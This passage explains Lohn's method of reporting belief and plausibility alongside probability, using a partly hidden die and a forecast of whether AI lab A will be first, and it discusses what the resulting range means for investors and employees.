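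Lohn suggests reporting how much is unknown alongside the probability. He imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. One face certainly has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star has a strength of 1/6, which he calls belief. Four faces could have one, so the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

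If we likewise treat the pooled 35% for lab A as only half reliable, belief that lab A will be first is 17.5%, belief that it won't is 32.5%, and the other 50% is ignorance. Adding the ignorance to the belief that lab A will be first gives a plausibility of 67.5%. A range from 17.5% to 67.5% is too wide to help an investor who needs to know whether lab A's chance is 35% or 40%, but it still gives an employee reason not to accept a large pay cut for shares that will be valuable only if lab A wins.
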